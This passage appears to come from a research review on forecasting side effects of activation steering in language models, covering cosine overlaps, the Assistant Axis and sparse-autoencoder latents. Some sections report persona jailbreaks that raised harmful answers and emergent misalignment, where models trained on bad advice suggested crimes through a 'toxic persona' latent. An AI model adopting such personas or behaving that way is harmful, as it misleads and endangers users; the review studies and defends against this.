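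Readers can compare overlap figures only if each study reports the exact model and checkpoint, the layer, the tokens it averages over, and the extraction formula. Each study should also publish its prompts, including any system prompt, and say whether the contrast is with a neutral answer or with the opposite trait. It should specify any standardising, centring or projection, and whether the cosines were computed before or after those steps.

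The full table of signed cosines is more useful than an average, provided the positive end of each trait is labeled. Each trait also needs a reliability estimate, preferably from two extractions with different questions and instructions, so that readers can correct the cosines for attenuation. The study should also include a baseline of unrelated concepts extracted in the same way.

Repeating the whole table of overlaps under another reasonable choice would also help. Geng's group did this for the filtering of answers. Under five stricter filters, the similarities between 112 traits correlated with the originals at 0.96 or higher. A developer could make the same comparison across layers, prompt formats and personas to see whether the ranking of overlaps is stable enough to use in deciding which side effects to test first.

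## Shared axes that run through many traits

A table of cosines lists every pair of traits separately, but many of the overlaps may come from a single component that many trait directions contain, called a shared axis. Steering toward any of those traits would also push the model along the shared axis, which can change all the others. If shared axes cause most spillover, the overlap between two traits matters less than how strongly each trait aligns with the axis.

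### One common component

Let m be a shared axis of length one, and suppose that every trait direction has the form

vᵢ = aᵢm + √(1 − aᵢ²) rᵢ

The number aᵢ, called the loading, lies between −1 and 1 and says how much of the axis the direction contains. The vector rᵢ is the part specific to the trait. It has length one and is at right angles to m and to the specific parts of all other traits. In the dot product of two trait directions, every term except the first then vanishes:

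cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = aᵢaⱼ

Suppose the warmth and flattery directions overlap only through a shared axis m. If warmth has a loading of 0.6 on m and flattery has a loading of 0.5, their overlap is 0.30. Removing m from both directions reduces the overlap to 0, and the warmth direction keeps 0.8 of its original length. If warmth's loading were 0.95, it would keep only 0.31.

The model is easy to test because it describes the 276 cosines among 24 traits with only 24 free parameters, one loading per trait. If the model holds, we can split any four traits into two pairs and multiply the two pairs' cosines, and the product will be a₁a₂a₃a₄ however we pair them.

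A single shared axis does not fully explain the Big Five cosines published by Bhandari's group. If it did, multiplying the cosines of two separate pairs among any four traits would give the same product however the traits were paired. For agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, the three products are 0.228, 0.082 and 0.013. The best-fitting single axis, after reversing neuroticism into emotional stability, has loadings of 0.78 for stability, 0.77 for openness, 0.61 for extraversion, 0.58 for agreeableness and 0.42 for conscientiousness. These loadings account for 92% of the total squared overlap but only about 45% of the variation between pairs, so they predict poorly which pairs overlap most. For example, they imply a cosine of 0.25 between conscientiousness and extraversion, but the measured value is 0.04.

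Traits can share an axis even when their average cosine is near zero, because positive and negative loadings cancel. The cosines from Bhandari's group, for example, have a typical size of about 0.4 but average only 0.01 when their signs are kept. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports average cosines of about 0.09 and 0.08 between Big Five directions in two models and calls the directions weakly correlated, but negative cosines lower these averages too, because neuroticism points away from conscientiousness and extraversion.

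A shared axis can also produce asymmetric spillover. Suppose that behaviour j changes by bⱼ for each unit of movement along m, and that the specific parts of other traits do not affect it. Steering by α along trait i then changes behaviour j by

αaᵢbⱼ

The values of aⱼ and bⱼ can differ. If flattery responds strongly to the axis (b = 0.9) and warmth weakly (b = 0.3), one unit of steering toward warmth raises flattery by 0.54, while one unit toward flattery raises warmth by only 0.15, even though the cosine is 0.30 in both cases.

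### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed search for a shared axis among personas. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all trained to act as assistants. With help from a stronger model, they listed 275 roles, including "gamer", "oracle" and "hive", and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role.

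A judge then sorted the answers by whether the model had fully adopted the role, partly adopted it while still identifying as an AI, or not adopted it. Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over all tokens of the answers, separately for full and partial role-play. They dropped any group with fewer than ten answers, which left 377 to 463 role vectors per model. They recorded the default Assistant's activations the same way, using neutral system prompts or none.

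They then subtracted the average role vector and applied PCA. They repeated the procedure for 240 traits, using contrastive prompts and differences in means.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components needed for 70% of the variance among roles | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Components needed for 70% of the variance among traits | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Traits at one end of the first trait component | methodical, calm, conscientious | calm, solemn, serious | diplomatic, supportive, conscientious |
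| Traits at the other end | edgy, whimsical, mercurial | mercurial, edgy, temperamental | flippant, impulsive, visceral |

If the 240 trait directions were orthogonal and equally long, reaching 70% of the variance would take 168 components instead of four to seven. A few patterns, rather than a single axis, therefore account for most of the differences between traits.

The first role component runs from characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles fell in nearly the same order along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant lay only 3% of the range from one end of this component, but between 27% and 50% from the nearer end on the next nine components.

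Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activation minus the average activation across all roles the model fully adopted. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first principal component of the roles was above 0.71. They recommend this definition over PCA because the first component may not mean the same thing in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, it did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from others.

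PCA can also miss a shared axis, because subtracting the average removes what the roles have in common. The first component then shows how the roles differ most, which depends on the list of roles. A list with fewer roles like ghost and bard might have produced a different first component. The agreement between the three models doesn't rule this out, since they all received the same list.

### Where the axis comes from

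To test whether the Assistant Axis comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the answers the assistant version had written and extracted the role vectors again. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the assistant version. The base model therefore already distinguishes the personas along nearly the same directions when it reads them. Because both models processed identical text, the experiment does not show that the base model would write such personas in the same way.

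Steering provides more direct evidence. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the activations of the base versions, and had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering toward the Assistant made both models describe supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, more often and spiritual or religious purposes less often.

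It also changed several traits at once. Both models called themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often. Gemma mentioned fewer traits associated with extraversion and neuroticism, while Llama mentioned fewer associated with openness. Some of these declines may be artefacts of the scoring. It counted at most three traits per completion, so more mentions of kindness left less room for other traits. Even so, the same axis had partly different side effects in the two models.

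### Steering the assistant versions

Steering the assistant versions of the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to claim another identity. Qwen invented human biographies, and Gemma tended to use nonhuman names. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose.

The axis also affects harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around safety training. These jailbreaks assigned the model a persona likely to comply, and they elicited harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without a persona. Steering toward the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers, mostly because the model redirected the conversation and only slightly because it refused more often.

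Lu and colleagues also tested a milder edit called activation capping, which acts only when the model moves too far from the Assistant. With u for the Assistant Axis at length one and τ for a threshold,

x′ = x − min(x · u − τ, 0) u

Capping leaves an activation above the threshold unchanged and raises one below it to the threshold. Capping activations in 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

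These experiments show that one direction can change many behaviours, as the shared-axis model requires, but not that it causes spillover between other traits. To test this, Lu and colleagues would have had to steer toward individual traits, such as calmness or flippancy, and check whether traits with larger loadings on the axis disturbed each other more.

### Evaluation, potency and activity

Psychologists have found a few shared axes in word meanings. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and colleagues had people rate words on scales such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. Three factors account for most of the variation in such ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Emotion research uses two similar dimensions: valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is).

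Kozlowski and colleagues compared the human factors with those in the word embeddings of language models. A survey of 301 words reproduced evaluation, potency and activity. In the models, the first component was also evaluation, and bad–good was its strongest scale at every model size. The second was closer to vibrancy than to potency, since it separated words like "plain" from words like "spicy" and "fiery". The third corresponded roughly to activity.

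Emotion directions have a similar first axis. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated an earlier study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of 171 emotions, and Hollowell averaged Gemma's activations for each emotion and subtracted the overall average. The first principal component explained 26.7% of the variance between emotions and correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.72. The second explained 13.4% and correlated with arousal at 0.67, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell does not count the arousal result as replicated.

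Much of the valence axis may come from the words themselves. The correlation with valence was already 0.48 in Gemma's token embeddings, compared with 0.18 for arousal. The model looks up these embeddings before any layer has processed the context.

Valence is also the more dependable axis in other studies. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), the first component alone correlated with valence at up to 0.89, while arousal was spread over later components. However, the valence scores came from the model's own ratings of the emotions. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares 21 sets of emotion directions with human ratings. The correlation with at least one set of ratings exceeded 0.8 for valence in 14 of the 21 and for arousal in only four. Each set of directions covered only six emotions, so the individual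 correlations are imprecise.

A general good–bad axis could connect traits that have little else in common. *Value Entanglement* (2026) finds that some models conflate moral, economic and grammatical goodness. It suggests that training a model on one kind of harmful behaviour may shift or reverse this entangled axis, which would explain why other harmful behaviours sometimes appear too. The paper leaves testing this to future work.

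### What the leading persona axis measures

The first persona component looks partly like evaluation (good versus bad). "Conscientious" and "supportive" are at the Assistant's end of the trait component, and "bitter" and "petty" are at the other end. Steering base models toward the Assistant also makes them describe themselves as kinder.

But evaluation does not explain the roles' positions on the axis well. Few people would consider a bard or a romantic worse than an examiner. Lu and colleagues also note that angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, although one is good and the other evil. When they asked models in various roles for harmful information, models playing a demon gave harmful answers more often than models playing an angel. Across all roles, position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at only 0.39 to 0.52. Moving away from the Assistant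 seems to make bad behaviour possible without determining whether it occurs.

Activity, or arousal, fits some of the evidence better. In Gemma and Qwen, the first trait component runs from calm and methodical to mercurial and edgy, and Lu and colleagues label it "regulated" versus "reactive". In Llama, they describe the corresponding component as agreeable versus antagonistic, which is closer to evaluation. The axis may combine activity and evaluation, with calm, agreeable professionals at one end and volatile, theatrical characters at the other.

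Assistant-likeness describes where the default persona lies on the axis, but it doesn't explain well why the axis exists, since a similar axis is present before assistant training. The axis could also reflect writing style, since consultants write plainer, more explanatory prose than prophets. Having people rate the 275 roles on evaluation, potency and activity, and measuring the style of the answers, would help separate these explanations.

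### Testing the shared axis against pairwise overlap

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They measured 67 assistant behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, they steered toward the 47 to 52 behaviours whose directions reliably changed the intended behaviour, and a judge scored every answer on all 67.

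If one shared axis caused all spillover, the matrix would follow the pattern aᵢbⱼ, a single list of loadings multiplied by a single list of sensitivities. A pattern of this kind accounted for about 64% of the variance in all three models. Initiative, examples and step-by-step support increased together while short answers decreased, or the reverse. The pattern remained after Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for answer length, so length alone doesn't explain it. Without steering, the largest pattern in the same 67 scores explained at most 10% of the variance.

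Cosines may not reveal the dominant pattern in behaviour. Ong and colleagues predicted the spillover of behaviours they had left out of the fit, first from the original cosines and then from cosines computed after removing the leading component from all directions. They repeated both predictions after whitening the space using the spread of ordinary activations. The table shows the share of the variance in spillover that each version predicted.

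| Predictor | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.061 | 0.009 | 0.194 |
| Cosine without the leading component | 0.056 | 0.231 | 0.029 |
| Cosine after whitening | 0.215 | 0.232 | 0.16–0.17 |
| Cosine after whitening, without the leading component | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.026–0.032 |

After whitening, removing one component eliminated most of the overlap's power to predict spillover in every model. The remaining overlap between individual pairs of traits predicted at most about 3% of the variance, which supports the idea of a shared axis.

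The unwhitened cosines in Gemma-3-12B are an exception. Removing the leading component raised the share of variance they predicted from 0.009 to 0.231, so the largest component that the directions shared had little to do with spillover and obscured a relationship between the remaining overlap and spillover. Someone who measures only the directions can't tell which case applies. Even the best version predicted less than a quarter of the variance, far below the 64% that the dominant behavioural pattern accounted for, so a trait's loading on a shared direction is at best a rough guide to its side effects.

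The dominant pattern also doesn't account for much of the spillover that matters for safety. It held about 70% of the total squared size of the statistically significant spillovers, but close to half of the individual spillovers came mostly from something else. For four core safety behaviours, its share was 41% and 43% in the two Gemma models and 60% in Qwen. A developer who looked only at this pattern could predict large changes in how much the model explains but miss a change in refusals.

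### A common effect without a common direction

Directions that barely overlap can also have the same side effect. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a Qwen 3.5 model along directions for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. The largest cosine between any two was 0.086. In 50 agent tasks, all five directions made the model ask the user for help less often, even the deference direction, which should have made it ask more often. Yap concludes that the five directions mainly affect one disposition, whether the model acts independently or defers to the user.

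The case for a shared axis is weaker than it looks. The five directions came from four different layers, so most of the cosines are hard to interpret. The autonomy score also counts a task as autonomous whenever the model asks the user no questions, even if the model does nothing. The directions for persistence and risk calibration had the same effect on this score (1.29 standard deviations), and Yap reports that both mostly suppressed tool use. The other three directions made the model use more tools on its own initiative, which is better evidence for a common effect.

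If this result holds up, a shared axis may exist in the later layers, which determine what the model does, but not in the layers the trait directions came from.

### Separating the two explanations

One way to separate the shared axis from pairwise overlap is to split each cosine, written cᵢⱼ, into a shared part aᵢaⱼ and a remainder, and to estimate their effects on spillover separately:

S(i → j) = β₀ + β₁aᵢaⱼ + β₂(cᵢⱼ − aᵢaⱼ) + error

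Every push should have the same length. If overlap has the same effect whatever its source, β₁ and β₂ will be equal. If only the shared axis matters, β₂ will be zero. If the shared part is a harmless by-product of extraction, such as a common response style, β₁ will be zero and β₂ positive.

The loadings for a pair should come from an axis estimated without either trait, since otherwise the axis would partly fit the overlap it is supposed to explain. The analysis should also correct for measurement error, because each loading is estimated from many traits while the remainder depends on a single noisy cosine. Without a correction, noise would push β₂ toward zero and make the shared axis look more important even if both parts mattered equally.

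Steering allows a stronger test. In the example with a loading of 0.6, a push of length α toward warmth consists of 0.6α along m and 0.8α along the specific part. Researchers could apply each part separately and compare it with a random push of the same length. If the shared axis causes the spillover, the push along m alone should raise flattery about as much as the full edit does, and the push along the specific part should raise warmth with little effect on flattery. However, one direction may not contain everything the traits have in common. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026), removing the valence axis from Qwen3-4B's activations lowered a retrained classifier's score at recognising positive and negative film reviews only from 0.909 to 0.907, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

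If the shared-axis model passed these tests, a developer could forecast spillover among 24 traits with 24 behavioural measurements instead of 552. They would steer along m once, measure the change in every trait, and multiply each change by the loading of the trait to be edited. If one unit along m raised flattery by 30 points, one unit along a warmth direction with a loading of 0.6 should raise it by 18. The forecast effect of editing warmth on flattery could also differ from that of editing flattery on warmth.

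## Shared sparse-autoencoder latents as a finer predictor

Two traits can share something that most other traits lack. Warmth and flattery, for example, might both involve giving compliments. An axis shared by dozens of traits would not capture this, and the cosine between the two traits' directions would mix it with everything else the directions contain. Sparse autoencoders split an activation into many small components called latents, so researchers can check which ones two traits share.

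### Writing a trait direction as a sum of latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of an existing language model. In the standard form, which *LangFIR* (2026) sets out, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f(x), with one number per latent. The decoder has a direction dᵢ for each latent i. It multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active latents:

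‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The penalty makes most latents zero for any given token. Keeping only the largest values also does this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE for GPT-4o with 2.1 million latents, of which at most 64 are active per token. Researchers interpret a latent by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

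To decompose the direction for trait A, we can run the encoder on every activation from the trait-showing and trait-lacking answers, average each latent within the two groups, and subtract. With decoder directions of length one, this gives

v_A = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ + r_A

The weight aᵢ is positive if latent i is more active in trait-showing answers and negative if it is less active. The residue r_A is the part of the difference that the SAE does not reconstruct.

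Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found that running the encoder on the finished trait direction gives misleading results. They encoded a direction for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, and then a vector of zeros. The strongest latent was the same for both, with a value of 95 for corrigibility and 89 for the zeros, so it came almost entirely from the encoder's bias. The ReLU also rules out the negative weights needed for latents that are more active on the trait-lacking side, which made up 51% of the latents active on the contrast prompts. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sides separately, as above.

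### The two parts of a cosine

If trait B has weights bᵢ, the dot product of the two trait directions is

v_A · v_B = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢbⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ) + R

where R collects all terms that involve a residue. Dividing by the lengths of v_A and v_B turns this into the cosine. The first sum is the contribution of latents that both traits use. It can be negative if one trait raises latents that the other lowers. The second sum comes from overlap between different latents.

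The first sum might predict spillover better than the whole cosine because the two forecasts make different assumptions about the read-out direction g_B. Leaving out the residue, a push of length α along trait A changes behaviour B by

(α / ‖v_A‖) Σᵢ aᵢ(g_B · dᵢ)

If each latent affects behaviour B in proportion to its weight in trait B, so that g_B · dᵢ = kbᵢ, then the spillover is proportional to Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ, the first sum alone. The cosine rule instead assumes that g_B points along v_B, so latent i also affects B through every other latent whose direction overlaps with its own.

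Later layers might filter out interference between different latents, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did when overlaps were small.

A large contribution to the cosine from the second sum suggests that the two traits use different but related latents. If latents pointed in random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, the sum's positive and negative terms would mostly cancel, and it would typically contribute only about 0.02.

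### Scores for shared latents

The simplest weighted score applies the cosine formula to the weights:

w(A, B) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σᵢ aᵢ² · Σᵢ bᵢ²)

A cruder score takes the k latents with the largest weights for each trait, giving the sets T_A and T_B, and computes their Jaccard overlap, the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |T_A ∩ T_B| / |T_A ∪ T_B|

Latents should count as shared only if their weights have the same sign. Two random sets of 100 latents from an SAE with 65,000 would have only 0.15 latents in common on average. As with cosines, though, unrelated concepts are a fairer baseline. (*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) applies the Jaccard measure to sets of model weights and reports an overlap of 0.24 between power-seeking and wealth-seeking.)

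In an invented example, warmth has a weight of 0.8 on a latent for reassurance and 0.6 on one for compliments. Flattery has 0.6 on compliments and 0.8 on agreement with the user. Humour has 0.8 on small talk and 0.6 on jokes. Reassurance and agreement have a cosine of 0.22, reassurance and small talk have a cosine of 0.5, and so do compliments and jokes. All other pairs of latents are at right angles.

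| Pair | From shared latents | From different latents | Cosine | Jaccard overlap of the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth and flattery | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Warmth and humour | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The cosine predicts equal spillover from warmth to flattery and to humour, while both latent scores predict spillover only to flattery. Like the cosine, the latent scores can't predict asymmetric spillover.

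### Steering the Big Five through latents

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, built almost everything needed to test these scores. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and an SAE with 32,768 latents. For each Big Five trait, they averaged the activations for high-trait and low-trait text, encoded both averages with the SAE, and ranked the latents by the difference between the two encodings. Encoding an average can miss a latent that is strongly active in only a few texts. They then steered with several latents at once and searched for the number of latents and steering strength that best expressed the trait without hurting general performance.

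Steering openness required 25 trait-raising latents, while steering extraversion required nine trait-raising and four trait-lowering latents. When human judges compared steered with unsteered text, they identified the more conscientious text in 98% of cases but the more open text in only 30%.

Courtis and Hu scored each edit only on the trait it targeted. They expect that the edits also changed other traits, but leave measuring this to future work. They also do not report how many latents the five traits share, although this would be easy to calculate from their ranked lists.

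### The Assistant and its personas

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Many Are My Names* that the default assistant and the characters it plays share many latents. They recorded latents at three layers of Gemma-3-4B-IT while it answered as itself, played one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) or wrote a story. After filtering out rare and indiscriminate latents, they found that 24 of 108 latents at layer 9 were reasonably active for the Assistant and all four personas, as were 20 of 225 at layer 17 and 9 of 196 at layer 22.

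Some of these latents correspond to recognisable Assistant traits. One at layer 17 makes the model validate the user's feelings, and it was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every persona. Steering with it changed both the Assistant and the personas, but not story characters. An effect can therefore spread between characters through a shared latent, but it also depends on what the model is doing.

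The study's most useful contribution to predicting spillover is its control for geometric overlap. Danilov and colleagues computed an axis from the Assistant to the personas, similar to the Assistant Axis, and measured how far steering with a latent moved later activations along it. A latent could move them merely because its direction overlaps with the axis. To estimate that effect, they steered with 40 random latents and, at each later layer, fitted a line predicting the movement from the cosine between the latent's direction and the axis. They then subtracted this prediction from the movement each latent of interest caused.

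They applied this to 11 latents that make text more literary and, when suppressed, bring back the Assistant. At the layer where each latent had its largest effect, the gap between steering up and steering down exceeded the prediction by 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations of the random latents. Latents with equal cosines can thus have quite different effects. These figures probably exaggerate the typical difference, because they chose the latents for their effects on text and report the best layer for each.

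In one contrary result, a latent that makes personas describe themselves in AI-like terms moved the model toward the personas instead of the Assistant. Danilov's group attributes this to the latent's cosine similarity of 0.48 with one of the 11 literary latents, so overlap between different latents may have affected the result.

The study also shows why latent steering needs a comparison with random directions. At layer 9, 36 of 50 random directions of similar strength changed the text consistently enough to pass the researchers' test, although none of them brought out the Assistant.

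### Persona latents in emergent misalignment

The clearest example of a latent that links otherwise distant behaviours comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Wang's group at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or incorrect advice in a field such as health, law or car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

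To find the cause, Wang and colleagues measured latent activity on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and compared the model before and after training. They took 1,000 latents whose activity had increased, steered the original GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while keeping the text mostly coherent. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering toward it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the trained models.

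Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Training on bad advice strengthens a malicious character, because doing so makes bad advice more likely, and the character's other behaviours become more likely too. In the terms used here, giving bad car advice and recommending crime share a latent.

Different latents also had different side effects. The toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas a latent for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. A single score for how "misaligned" a direction is would hide these differences. The ten directions overlap more than those of random latents, and the largest cosines are among four latents related to sarcasm. None of the trained models behaved just like the original model steered with any one latent, so a forecast would have to combine several.

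The latents also gave early warning of misalignment. The toxic persona latent became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. However, this warning comes from a model that has already been trained. To predict spillover before training, a developer would need to know which latents the training data will strengthen.

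Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar latents in four open-weight models, so the pattern is not specific to GPT-4o. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought the rates of misaligned models back to nearly their original levels.

### Mapping which values move

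In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closer to a spillover matrix. They chose 25 latents that were strongly active on the words "your values" in the prompt, amplified each a hundredfold, and used a questionnaire to measure 17 values in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT. The models answered in 125 roles. An algorithm used the responses from 100 roles to infer a graph of which values influence which others, and the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the other 25 roles and on new questions.

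The table shows how often other values changed after a latent changed a given value, both when a graph predicted a change and when it did not. GPT-4o drew up the second graph using Schwartz's theory of values.

| Graph and model | Predicted to change | Predicted to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from responses, Gemma | 57% | 51% |
| Inferred from responses, Llama | 74% | 46% |
| Drawn up by GPT-4o, Gemma | 43% | 53% |
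| Drawn up by GPT-4o, Llama | 49% | 55% |

The inferred graph was fairly informative for Llama but barely informative for Gemma. The graph based on theory was misleading, because the values predicted to stay the same changed more often than those predicted to change. Relations between values in human psychology may therefore be a poor guide to spillover in a model.

On average, a latent moved about four values, while a role prompt moved 14.6 in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama. Kang and colleagues conclude that latents are more precise, but they did not match the two methods for strength, so some of the difference could reflect weaker edits. The study also has no trait directions, so its matrix can't show whether values that share more latents move together.

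### Overlap between different latents

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering with one latent affects another that merely overlaps with it. They steered two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, with latents unrelated in meaning to a target latent and measured whether next-word predictions moved toward words associated with the target. The shift was larger when the two latents' directions had a higher cosine, even after controlling for remaining similarity in meaning. The second sum in the decomposition therefore has some effect beyond that of shared latents, at least in small models.

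Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured the total disturbance a latent causes by steering with it and counting how many latents in a later layer changed noticeably. Duan tested 300 latents in each of four models. In GPT-2-small, the best single predictor of this count was crowding, the average size of the cosines between a latent's direction and those of its nearest neighbours, with a rank correlation of 0.466. Geometry predicted almost nothing in Pythia-70M (0.087 on held-out latents). In Llama-3.1-8B, the best single predictor was the size of a latent's direct effect on the model's output (0.464).

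These forecasts were good enough to help choose latents. In Llama, latents that Duan predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer other latents, per unit of effect on the output, than latents predicted to be messy. But the forecasts do not identify which latents change, so they cannot be used to fill in the cells of a spillover matrix.

### Learning the effects of steering

Instead of inferring spillover from geometry, one can measure how steering changes latents and fit a model to the results. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, steered Gemma-2-2B with 50,000 different vectors. For each, they ran the text that the steered model wrote back through the unsteered model and recorded the average change y in every latent. They then fitted a linear map from the steering vector x to these changes:

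ŷ = xM + b

Each column of M estimates the read-out direction of one latent, which can differ greatly from the latent's decoder direction. For example, one latent is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it makes the model write years.

Chalnev and colleagues used the map to design vectors that raise a chosen latent with few side effects. Across nine topics, these vectors averaged 0.36 on a combined score for topic and coherence, compared with 0.22 for difference-in-means vectors and 0.13 for the latents' own decoder directions.

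The same map could forecast spillover between traits. If ŷᵢ is the predicted change in latent i when steering along trait A, then Σᵢ bᵢŷᵢ forecasts the change in trait B. This can differ from the forecast change in A when steering along B. Fitting the map would require many steering runs, but only once for each model and layer, however many traits a developer compares. Chalnev's group tested the map on topics and moods such as weddings and anger, so its accuracy for personality traits is unknown.

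### Latents are not fixed units

An SAE often splits one concept into several latents. Suppose the compliments latent in the worked example splits into two with a cosine of 0.9, and warmth uses one while flattery uses the other. The contribution of shared latents falls from 0.36 to zero, and 0.32 of this moves to overlap between different latents. Both latent scores are now zero, although the traits are as closely related as before. Absorption causes a similar error. A general praise latent may stay inactive on praise for someone's looks because a more specific latent covers those cases, so two traits that both involve praise can seem to have little in common.

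Splitting also matters for experiments. Danilov's group assumes that a typical concept occupies two or three latents, and in a preliminary check, removing a single latent rarely changed the associated behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering works better when it includes similar latents. One remedy is to count two latents as shared if their cosine exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold brings the score closer to the plain cosine, so researchers should fix the threshold before looking at the spillover data.

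Retraining an SAE with a different random seed gives different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), only about 20% of the latents in one SAE had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.9 in an SAE trained from another seed. This share rose with longer training. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares latents by when they are active and finds no match for 68% of them between two seeds. The choice of SAE therefore changes how the cosine between two trait directions divides into shared latents, different latents and residue, though not the cosine itself. A latent score is credible only if it ranks pairs of traits similarly across several SAEs.

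The choice of top latents adds further uncertainty. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two selection rules gave almost the same overall results, but their sets of latents had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.698. The chosen latents may also reflect wording. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) finds that most latents selected as signs of reasoning respond to particular tokens or short phrases. Two traits could share many such latents because their example answers use similar words.

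A shared latent may not even have the same effect in every context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. Few latents changed the output in one consistent direction. Latents for facts, such as the country a city is in, had more orderly effects than latents involved in copying or following a rule, but even the effects of fact latents usually spanned several directions. A latent common to warmth and flattery might therefore affect a message of condolence differently from feedback on a poem.

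No latent score includes the residue, the part of a trait direction that the SAE does not reconstruct. The residue can make up a larger share of a trait direction than of an ordinary activation, because subtraction removes most of what the two groups of answers have in common. Researchers can check whether it matters by steering with the reconstructed part and the residue separately. If the residue alone changes behaviour, the latents miss part of the trait. A different kind of SAE may also help. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) proposes training each layer's latents to predict those of the next layer, and the last layer's to predict the model's output. This should favour latents that later layers use.

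### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared shared latents with plain cosines on the same spillover matrix. Duan compares several predictors, but only for the total disturbance each latent causes. The studies of personality, personas and values each lack either a spillover matrix or the trait directions.

Most of the ingredients exist. Ong and colleagues already have a spillover matrix for Gemma-3-4B, and Google has released SAEs for several of that model's layers. Researchers could split each cosine into its three parts and fit

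S(A → B) = β₀ + β₁(shared latents) + β₂(different latents) + β₃(residue) + error

If the plain cosine is the right summary, β₁, β₂ and β₃ will be equal. If latents add information, β₁ will be larger than the other two, and the fitted equation will predict spillover better than the cosine does on held-out behaviours. The result should also hold for SAEs trained from different seeds, because otherwise it might depend on how one SAE happened to divide up the activations.

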